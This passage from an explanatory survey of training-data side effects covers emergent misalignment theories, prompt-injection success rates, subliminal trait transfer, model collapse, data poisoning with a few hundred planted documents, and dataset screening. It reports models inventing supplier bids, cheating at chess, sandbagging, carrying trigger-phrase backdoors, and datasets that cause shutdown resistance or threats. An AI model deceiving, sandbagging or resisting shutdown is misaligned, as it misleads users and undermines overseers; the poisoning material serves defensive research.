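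The same commentary suggests that the removal made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. This is the commentator's inference, as Anthropic reported the attack results without linking them to the missing training. The figures below are for both models with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards.

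| Where the agent was working | Opus 4.7: successful attacks | Opus 4.8: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, single attempt | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Writing code, at least one success in 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Operating a computer, single attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Operating a computer, at least one success in 200 attempts | 7.14% | 50.0% |
| Browsing the web, share of attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% |

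On this evidence, the link is only a reasonable guess. A model with no practice against hostile agents might well obey hostile text more readily, but Opus 4.8 resisted browser attacks better than Opus 4.7, which the explanation doesn't predict. That comparison may overstate Opus 4.8's improvement, because the attackers had developed their browser attacks against Opus 4.7. The computer-use test had only 14 cases.

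*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), which presents 6,575 such datasets, reports that the cause was discovered after Opus 4.7's release. Anthropic's account of the episode does not date the discovery. If the paper is right, customers used the affected model before anyone had found the cause.

Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. Later results suggest this is hard. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation while inventing supplier bids. Neither result shows whether Anthropic had brought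 back the old training.

### Three explanations

Ye and colleagues compare the three main explanations that researchers have proposed for side effects like these. The explanations overlap, but each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What fine-tuning changes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Which kind of character the model imitates | Broad effects that depend on the motive the examples imply |
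| Ordinary learning from the data | Answers to prompts that resemble the training data | Effects that fade as prompts become less similar |
| Geometry of internal representations | The model's internal state, along directions that many subjects share | Effects that researchers can add or remove by shifting that state |

Persona selection starts from the fact that pre-training text has many kinds of author, so a model learns to write like all of them. Fine-tuning then makes some of these characters more likely than others. Bayes' rule gives an idealised version, in which $A$ is a careful assistant, $B$ is a malicious one and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the training examples:

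$$\frac{P(B\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid B)}{P(x_i\mid A)}$$

If each of 400 examples is 2% more likely to come from $B$, the odds in favour of $B$ rise by a factor of $1.02^{400}$, or about 2,750. Real training doesn't do this calculation, but the calculation shows how hints too faint to notice in any one example could add up.

The security-course experiment strongly supports this explanation. A teacher and a saboteur might write the same insecure code, but only the saboteur would hide the flaw from a user who hadn't asked for it. The bird names also fit, since a writer who uses them probably lived in the nineteenth century. Persona selection adds much less in the cases of Tülu 3 and the lightning rod, where a habit tied to one form of question is enough to explain the behaviour.

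The geometric explanation concerns activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can treat such a list, $h$, as a point in space and look for a direction, $v$, that goes with a trait such as malice. If $v$ has length one, they can remove that part of the activations:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* applies this idea to a small group of directions shared by four unrelated training subjects. The directions were already present before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are good evidence that the directions cause the behaviour in that experiment. They also support persona selection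 if the directions represent a character, which is an interpretation.

Such directions do not seem to be universal. Li and colleagues extracted one from each of several misaligned models and measured how closely they lined up, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77 in an OLMo model, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the medical-advice model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.28%. A safety tool built around one "misalignment direction" could therefore make a different model worse. *An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the effect.

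Li and colleagues favour the ordinary-learning explanation. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and recorded the original model's activations on each one. They did the same for the fine-tuning prompts and averaged the results to get a central point, $\mu$. The distance of a prompt from the training data was then

$$d = 1 - \frac{h\cdot\mu}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert \mu\rVert}$$

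Another model rated how harmful each answer was. After fine-tuning, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

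The correlation of −0.73 is impressive, but it somewhat overstates how reliable the distance is for a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which smooths out much of the noise, and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. The distance also failed to predict the effect of small rewordings. Adding a few random word fragments to the end of a question made the harmfulness score vary by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A more elaborate measure predicted these shifts better, but the researchers had to fit it to answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can't serve as a warning before training.

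They also argue that their results count against persona selection. Unlike the fine-tuned models, models told in their prompts to act evil showed almost no relationship between distance and harmfulness on average. But the correlation varied widely between models; it was −0.66 for an OLMo model and +0.69 for a Gemma model. The result does rule out the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with an evil character that behaves the same way everywhere. Persona selection could still be right if fine-tuning makes a bad character more likely mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

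The ordinary learning explanation is also incomplete, because the distance experiment doesn't show whether distance can explain why the user's purpose matters so much. None of the experiment's four main datasets was the security-course version of the insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, still describes the cause as an open question. For now, ordinary learning seems the best guide to where a side effect will appear, while persona selection is more useful for predicting what kind of behaviour it will be.

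A team can use both ideas without settling the dispute. Before training, the shop could ask what sort of employee would have written all 400 refund conversations. If that employee would be curt with everyone, the examples need more variety, even if each one applies the policy correctly. After training, the shop could test the assistant on subjects increasingly far from the data, starting with refunds and moving to other requests for money, delivery complaints, and finally questions unrelated to the shop. Some of the distant questions should copy the format of the training conversations, because Tülu 3's denial about the lightning rod depended on the form of the question. Each question also needs several wordings, since a few stray characters can change the answer.

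## Training on text that other models wrote

The shop could have asked a language model to write its 400 refund conversations. Developers often do this, because a model can produce thousands of examples in the time a person needs to write a handful. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. It can transfer much of a strong teacher's performance to a student that is cheaper to run, as Kitkana and Arora explain in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Models also filter pre-training text, label which of two answers is better and grade other models' work, as Feng, Springer and colleagues note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). A fault in one model can therefore reach the next without anyone writing it into the data.

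### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such fault from a reward signal to a later model. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

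GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time a pattern emerged. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which placed instructions to be playful and enthusiastic before each conversation. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Dividing mentions by responses, inside and outside that personality, gives

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

So goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response when the personality was on.

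OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion during training, because the same weights produce answers with and without the instructions.

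The habit could then reinforce itself, because developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples. A phrase that the reward has made more common enters the fine-tuning data, which trains the model to use it even more. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with more mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons than expected.

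OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

There is strong evidence that the reward caused the habit. Reused answers probably contributed to the habit in GPT-5.5, but this isn't proven because OpenAI did not report how much of it came from them.

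Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a worse habit could spread the same way. Suppose the reward had favoured answers that sounded certain. No single word marks overconfidence, so a search of the data would not find it. A tester might reasonably skip a personality that produces one response in 40, and retiring that personality would not remove the habit from the next model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

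A search for "goblin" in OpenAI's fine-tuning data could reveal the problem. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature*) showed that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it.

Researchers instructed one AI model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format and trained a second model, the student, on them. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls. After training, it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the base model did, as Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026). Misaligned teachers passed on their misbehaviour in the same way, even after the researchers removed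 numbers with unpleasant associations.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, $\Delta\theta_T$. Let $J$ be a table of how strongly each output that the student copies responds to each weight. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the student's first training step, $\delta\theta_S$, in a form that leads directly to the result:

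$$\delta\theta_S \propto J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\theta_T\cdot\delta\theta_S \propto \lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Here $J\,\Delta\theta_T$ is the change that the teacher's training made to those outputs. A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, and if the outputs changed at all, it points partly in the same direction. This holds whatever the outputs are about, so they can even be lists of numbers, provided that the teacher's training altered them slightly.

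The guarantee covers only one small step near the shared starting point, and Zhang and Chen note that it may fail once the teacher has moved far from that point. It also applies only to teachers whose weights have changed. Cloud and colleagues tested some teachers of this kind, but they also tested one that was simply given an instruction about owls. That teacher has the same weights as the student, so the theorem explains that experiment only by analogy.

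Kitkana and Arora tested whether the effect lasts over many steps, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had three spare outputs that the teacher's training ignored. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to copy only the teacher's spare outputs, and only on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10%. At 78% of the steps, copying the spare outputs also pushed the weights very slightly towards better digit reading. When the researchers removed this push from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still copied the spare outputs as well as before. At least in this small network, the slight push caused the transfer.

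### The dispute over the cause

Gisler and colleagues trained a model on ordinary sentences instead of lists of numbers. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a control model trained on paraphrases written without the instruction. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and under three for elephants and wolves, with no clear effect for owls.

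The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased insults about dolphins, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the insults showed no clear change, so repeated mentions of dolphins can't explain the result. The researchers relied mostly on models to check that the paraphrases kept their meaning, so faint hints may have remained.

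Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's size depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at moderate ranks, weak at very low or high ones, and absent when training adjusted all the weights.

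That conclusion hasn't held up. Feng and colleagues found that the comparison used one learning rate for every rank, although the smallest add-ons need a much higher one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on all its weights. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also produced the effect with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

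These results are a problem for developers who restrict fine-tuning in the hope of limiting side effects. Feng and colleagues found that penalising large weight changes made transfer stronger. They suggest that a tightly restricted student has little room to memorise individual lists, so it fits them with one simple change, such as a love of cats. They reported each setup at the learning rate that transferred the trait most, so a typical training run may transfer it less.

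Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's usual standing instructions in place. In one setup, the trained model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the same instructions were present, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them. A tester who uses different standing instructions from those in the product could miss a trait that customers will see.

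Researchers also disagree about what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mostly learns a single direction in the model's activations, called a steering vector when researchers add it to change behaviour. An instruction to love cats moves the teacher's activations along such a direction, and training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's along a similar one. When the team removed the direction from the teacher but kept the instruction, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Their account also predicts which traits will transfer. Adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to the original model produced no preference for those animals, and the students didn't acquire one either.

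This explains simple preferences well, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that more complicated traits can pass too:

| Trait | Original model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Not reported | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Trying to cheat at computer chess | 10.9% | Nearly all games | 58.3% |

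Answering in French when the prompt contains a woman's name is a backdoor, and neither women's names nor French appeared in the students' training data. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained a man's name or no name.

In the same paper, a student partly learned an arbitrary mathematical function from its teacher's answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fitted the best single steering vector they could find for the same task. On familiar inputs, the student's answers and the steering vector's answers each explained just under 40% of the variation in the correct answers. On inputs halfway between the familiar ones, the student's answers still explained 29%, but the steering vector's explained only 11%. A single steering vector therefore probably doesn't account for everything the student learned.

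The student had unusual help in the function, chess and main backdoor experiments, because it learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next word fragments, which contain much more information than the finished text. With text alone, the backdoor transfer needed a dataset 50 times as large and was weaker. Developers do distil from probabilities, but Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much these effects matter in commercial training. Even simple preferences do not transfer reliably. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the same topic can transfer strongly in one run and barely or not at all in another.

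### Whether the two models must be related

The theorem assumes that the teacher and student share a starting point, and early evidence suggested that transfer depends on this. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on a Qwen teacher's answers, and the Nemotron model then counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the task.

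Tang and colleagues studied this more systematically, using families of small models whose training histories are public. They counted how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column covers only those successful runs and gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise |
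|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur between models that don't share a starting point, but it is usually small in that case. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students also got worse at ordinary language.

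Tang and colleagues found much less difference between related and unrelated pairs when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But much of that signal may have been openly about animals. In a test where a Pythia model taught a larger one, the transfer almost disappeared once the researchers excluded animal names from the probabilities the student had to match.

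Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference also passed between model families through ordinary prose, in this case filtered answers to everyday requests. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people could often spot by reading.

The risk is therefore clearest when a model trains on the output of its own base model, as the shop's model would if it wrote its own practice conversations. The teacher's entry in the change record should include its base model and the standing instructions it had when it wrote the data. The instructions matter because the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as a neutral one. Researchers are also developing ways to recover a hidden trait from the data itself, such as the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

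### A student more harmful than its teacher

The students in *Beyond Owls* all fell short of their teachers. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the student's reasoning was much more harmful than the teacher's.

The researchers wanted a model to judge when a question about groups of people calls for treating those groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may have good reason to prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, while ethnicity should play no part in hiring a software engineer. Before this training, their main student model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 39.0% of 1,624 test questions correctly. The researchers gave the teacher model, DeepSeek-Chat, the correct answers to 4,800 training questions and had it write a short explanation for each, telling it to avoid harmful content. Training on these explanations raised the student's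 accuracy to 68.2%.

The researchers then compared the student's explanations with those that Llama had given before training. A toxicity classifier flagged suspect cases, and a language model judged whether the new explanation was more harmful, for instance by accepting a stereotype or missing a harmful assumption that the old one had caught. The language model confirmed 435 cases, or 26.8% of the test questions. The teacher's own explanations showed the same kinds of harm on only 2.0% of prompts. In 160 of the 435 cases, Llama's explanation before training had been safe.

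The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable because the student's figure counts explanations that became worse, whereas the teacher had no earlier version to compare against. DeepSeek-Chat was also both the teacher and the main judge, and may have judged its own style of reasoning too leniently. In a sample that people checked, 84.5% of its flags were correct. A stricter comparison would probably narrow the gap, but would close it only if it turned up a great many errors.

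The gap probably arose because the teacher was given each answer and told to be careful, while the student had to work out the answers itself and had learned only from the finished explanations. Pan and colleagues conclude that most of the harm emerged during the student's training. A reviewer would have found little wrong with the teacher's explanations, so the student's reasoning needs checking as well as its accuracy.

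Stronger safety instructions for the teacher cut harmful cases from 435 to 182, but also lowered accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment from 71.6% to 59.6%. Pan and colleagues preferred to train the student again on safer explanations for the cases that had gone wrong, which left 119 harmful cases and maintained accuracy. By their description, however, they made this repair using the same test questions that had revealed the problem, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

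### Model collapse

Damage can also build up when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues described this in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output loses most of its variety.

A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows why. Draw 100 values from one, fit a new curve to them, discard the old curve and draw the next 100 values from the new one. The variance, which measures the spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so each fitted curve is a little too narrow on average. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance after $k$ rounds, then

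$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2, \qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance remains on average across many repetitions. A few repetitions that keep much more raise this average, and a typical one keeps only about 13%. The standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the average variance constant, but a typical repetition still keeps only about 36%. The centre of the curve also drifts, because sampling errors accumulate from round to round.

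A rare subject can disappear completely from model-written text. If one support conversation in 1,000 is about a recalled product, a set of 1,500 generated conversations has about a 22% chance of containing none about recalls. A model trained only on a set with none would have no examples from which to learn to write one.

The main reply is that developers rarely throw away all their earlier data. Suppose the same experimenter keeps every value, adds 100 generated ones each round and fits the curve to the whole pile. Round $j$ now multiplies the expected variance by $1-1/(100j^2)$, and the losses soon become negligible:

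$$\prod_{j=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{100j^2}\right)\approx 0.984$$

About 98.4% of the variance remains however many rounds follow, even though the 100 real values' share of the accumulated data shrinks toward zero. Fresh real data works about as well. If half of each round's 100 values are new and real, and the experimenter discards all data from earlier rounds, the expected variance settles at about 98.7%.

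In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks, which deteriorated when generated data replaced the earlier data but not when it was added to the original. Shumailov and colleagues also saw much milder damage in a language model when they kept 10% of the original text. Collapse is therefore a real danger for a pipeline that trains only on its own output, but it is unlikely if the pipeline keeps its original data.

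Keeping real data preserves variety, but it does not remove a particular fault from the generated part. OpenAI, for example, still had to filter out text that mentioned goblins. Developers also need to know which data is real, and web pages are rarely labeled. A crawl made today will include pages credited to Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, experts that language models invented. An archive from before chatbots became popular avoids most generated text, but it contains nothing about events since then.

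## Checking training data before it is used

An archive from before chatbots excludes most generated text, but it can still contain pages written to corrupt the models trained on them. Planting such pages is called data poisoning. Researchers used to measure the danger by the share of the training data that was poisoned. This made large models look safer than small ones, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share.

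### How little planted data is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 word fragments of text per weight, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model a harmless backdoor, which was to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the input.

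The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was about equally strong in both. The models wrote normally without the trigger phrase.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught a Llama model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

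One possible reason is that a clean document weakens the backdoor only if it overlaps with the poisoned documents, meaning that learning from it also changes how the model responds to the trigger. If the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, almost no clean documents do this, however many there are.

The number of planted documents may matter less when clean examples compete with them. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes planted data that passes on an opinion of a person or thing through ordinary-looking answers. It reports that 2,000 planted examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, and concludes that the share was what mattered. A reviewer therefore can't rely on the number or the share alone.

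Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a related one. An earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), reports that a gibberish backdoor survived post-training when planted text made up 0.001% of the pre-training data, about six times the share that 250 documents make up for the 13-billion-weight model. At 0.1%, three of the four kinds of planted behaviour survived. More complicated behaviour may need more documents than gibberish does.

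Planted text can do harm without any trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the word fragments with medical misinformation. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. A benchmark that covers a whole field probably has few questions on the points the false text got wrong.

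Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as one between a drug and the disease it treats. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, and about four in five of its flags were correct. It examines only the model's answers, so it can protect a patient from a bad one but doesn't find the bad training text. The check also depends on the graph being complete and current, since a new treatment may be missing.

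In *Trained to betray*, a November post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to act maliciously. If a team downloads a poisoned checkpoint as its base model, screening its own training examples won't protect it.

### Screening a million documents

Suppose a team has 1,000,000 documents, of which 250 are bad. Its filter catches 90% of bad documents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It therefore catches 225 bad documents, misses 25 and also flags about 10,000 good ones. The share of flagged documents that are bad is

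$$\frac{0.9\times 250}{0.9\times 250 + 0.01\times 999{,}750} = \frac{225}{10{,}222.5}\approx 2.2\%$$

The filter makes few mistakes per document, but there are about 4,000 good documents for every bad one, so most of its flags are false alarms. Likewise, if harmful answers are rarer in ordinary use than in the test, fewer than four in five of the medical knowledge graph's flags will be correct.

The easiest response is to discard all 10,200 or so flagged documents unread, which removes about 1% of the data. That loss is usually acceptable for pre-training, but false alarms tend to cluster by subject. A filter for medical misinformation will probably flag many articles that debunk it, and discarding them would remove correct text on the subject the team is worried about.

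Reading the flagged documents at two minutes each would take about 340 hours. Running a second filter of the same quality on them could leave roughly 300 to read, two-thirds of them bad, but would raise the number of bad documents missed from 25 to about 48. The estimates for the second filter assume that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on similar language models.

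Spot checks are much weaker. A random sample of 1,000 documents has a 78% chance of containing none of the 250.

The harm the 25 missed documents could do depends on what they contain. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor, so the filter might have prevented it. But the 90% figure is an average over many kinds of bad document. If the 250 documents are near copies, the filter may catch almost all of them or almost none, and an attacker would try to write the kind it misses.

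A small fine-tuning dataset is short enough for one person to read in full. Someone at the shop could read all 400 refund conversations in about 13 hours. But the reader can still miss a problem, because each conversation may be acceptable by itself even if the set as a whole teaches the assistant something unwanted.

### What each check can see

The available checks look at different things, so adding a second filter often helps less than adding a different kind of check.

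| Check | What it examines | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source control | Who supplied the data, and whether anyone has altered it | Mistakes by a trusted supplier |
| Content filter | The wording of each example | Harm that comes from the whole set |
| Reading by people or language models | Examples and the patterns across them | Signals with no readable meaning |
| Persona vectors and other internal measures | A model's activations as it processes the data | Traits that nobody thought to measure or test |
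| Unsupervised discovery of hidden traits | Weight changes that several fine-tuned copies share | Traits that only some of the datasets pass on |
| Trained forecaster | Ratings of the data, combined with results from earlier training runs | Kinds of harm that the earlier runs did not include |
| Pilot fine-tune of a small model | Behaviour after training | Behaviour nobody tests, and effects that appear only in other models |

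Checking where data comes from takes the fewest resources of these methods, and it works without anyone knowing what a bad document looks like. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of Souly's co-authors, told Nolan (2025, *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*) that companies should treat data the way manufacturers treat their supply chains and verify sources more carefully. This is realistic for a dataset bought from one contractor but much harder for a web crawl with millions of publishers. It also doesn't stop honest errors such as "vegetative electron microscopy".

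Content filters work best on text that is openly harmful. For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote ten datasets of 1,000 examples, each showing one fault in one field, and kept only examples that a safety monitor let through. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on such data still made it misbehave in ways unrelated to that fault.

They also asked language models to remove the bad examples from a mixture of 1,000. Half were ordinary questions and answers, a quarter were flattering business advice, and a quarter were coding answers that deliberately fell short of what the model could do, which researchers call sandbagging. The models were particularly bad at spotting sandbagging. A deliberately weak answer contains nothing forbidden, so recognizing one requires knowing how good the answer could have been. Mavroudis made a similar point about finished models: it is easy to notice when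 a model refuses to respond, but harder to notice when it has become slightly less helpful to some people.

### How well readers predict side effects

Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether a reader can tell what a dataset will do to a model. Each of their 6,575 datasets contains about 150 questions and answers and causes a model trained on it to show at least one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, showing distress and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Many of the datasets look ordinary. For example, one consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

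In the human study, 21 machine-learning researchers made 168 predictions about 64 of the datasets. For each dataset, they saw ten examples, could open the rest, and chose which of the eight behaviours it would cause. Many datasets caused several of these behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted any of those as correct. They also reported a stricter score that accepts only the target behaviour. They gave the same test to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

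| What counts as correct | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers did only a little better than chance, and lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and the study excluded four other people who failed an attention check. They also had some sense of when they were guessing, since their accuracy rose with their stated confidence.

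The language model's 86% score is inflated, because when the model missed the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study caused. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the researchers did. The 57% is a better measure of how well the model read the data, and it is still far above chance and the human score. Larger language models were not consistently better at the task.

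A real reviewer has a harder job than the study's participants, who knew that each dataset caused a behaviour on a list of eight. In another test, Ye and colleagues gave a language model no list and let it guess four times what behaviour each dataset in the collection caused. For 19% of the datasets, none of the guesses matched the target behaviour.

Chen and colleagues asked language models whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a given fault noticeably more common, which is closer to the question a reviewer faces. Some of the datasets were harmless, so the right answer was often "no". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% on a balanced test where guessing would score 50%. The two studies used different data, but together they suggest that language models are better at recognising which side effect a dataset has than at judging whether it has one. A reviewer needs to know first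 whether there is a side effect, because most datasets are fine.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026), by contrast, states that neither people nor frontier language models can effectively identify the signals it studies. These are hidden signals like those in subliminal learning, which give a reader no clues. For ordinary prose, Ye and colleagues' results show that careful reading by a language model helps somewhat.

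Their collection can't show how common side effects are, because it includes only datasets that have them. All the datasets are artificial and much smaller than those used commercially. The tests covered only single replies, and language models did most of the judging. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same dataset again.

### Measures from inside the model

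A reviewer can also look at how a model's activations respond to the data. Ye and colleagues mention persona vectors as one tool for this. These are directions for character traits such as flattery, and researchers find them by comparing the model's activations when it shows a trait with those when it doesn't.

To screen a dataset, the reviewer has the untrained model write its own answer, $\hat{y}_i$, to each prompt $x_i$, then compares it with the answer in the data, $y_i$. If $h$ is the average activation over an answer and $v$ is the persona vector with length one, the score for $n$ examples is

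$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,\hat{y}_i)\big]\cdot v$$

A clearly positive score means training may push the model towards the trait. The score subtracts the model's own answers because data no more flattering than those answers shouldn't make the model more flattering. The reviewer can also score examples individually and read the highest-scoring ones first.

In the shop's case, a vector for rudeness might show that the refund conversations are slightly curter than the assistant's usual replies, even if no single one seems rude. But the check only covers the traits a team chooses to measure, so a team that measures flattery and malice will miss nineteenth-century opinions. Kinds of misbehaviour that look alike can also have different vectors, as Li and colleagues found for bad medical advice and insecure code.

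*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check preference data, which consists of pairs of answers marked as better and worse, without naming the traits to look for in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. A statistical test then picks out the features that differ most between the better and worse answers. The result is a list of concepts that training on the data might reward, which a person can review beforehand.

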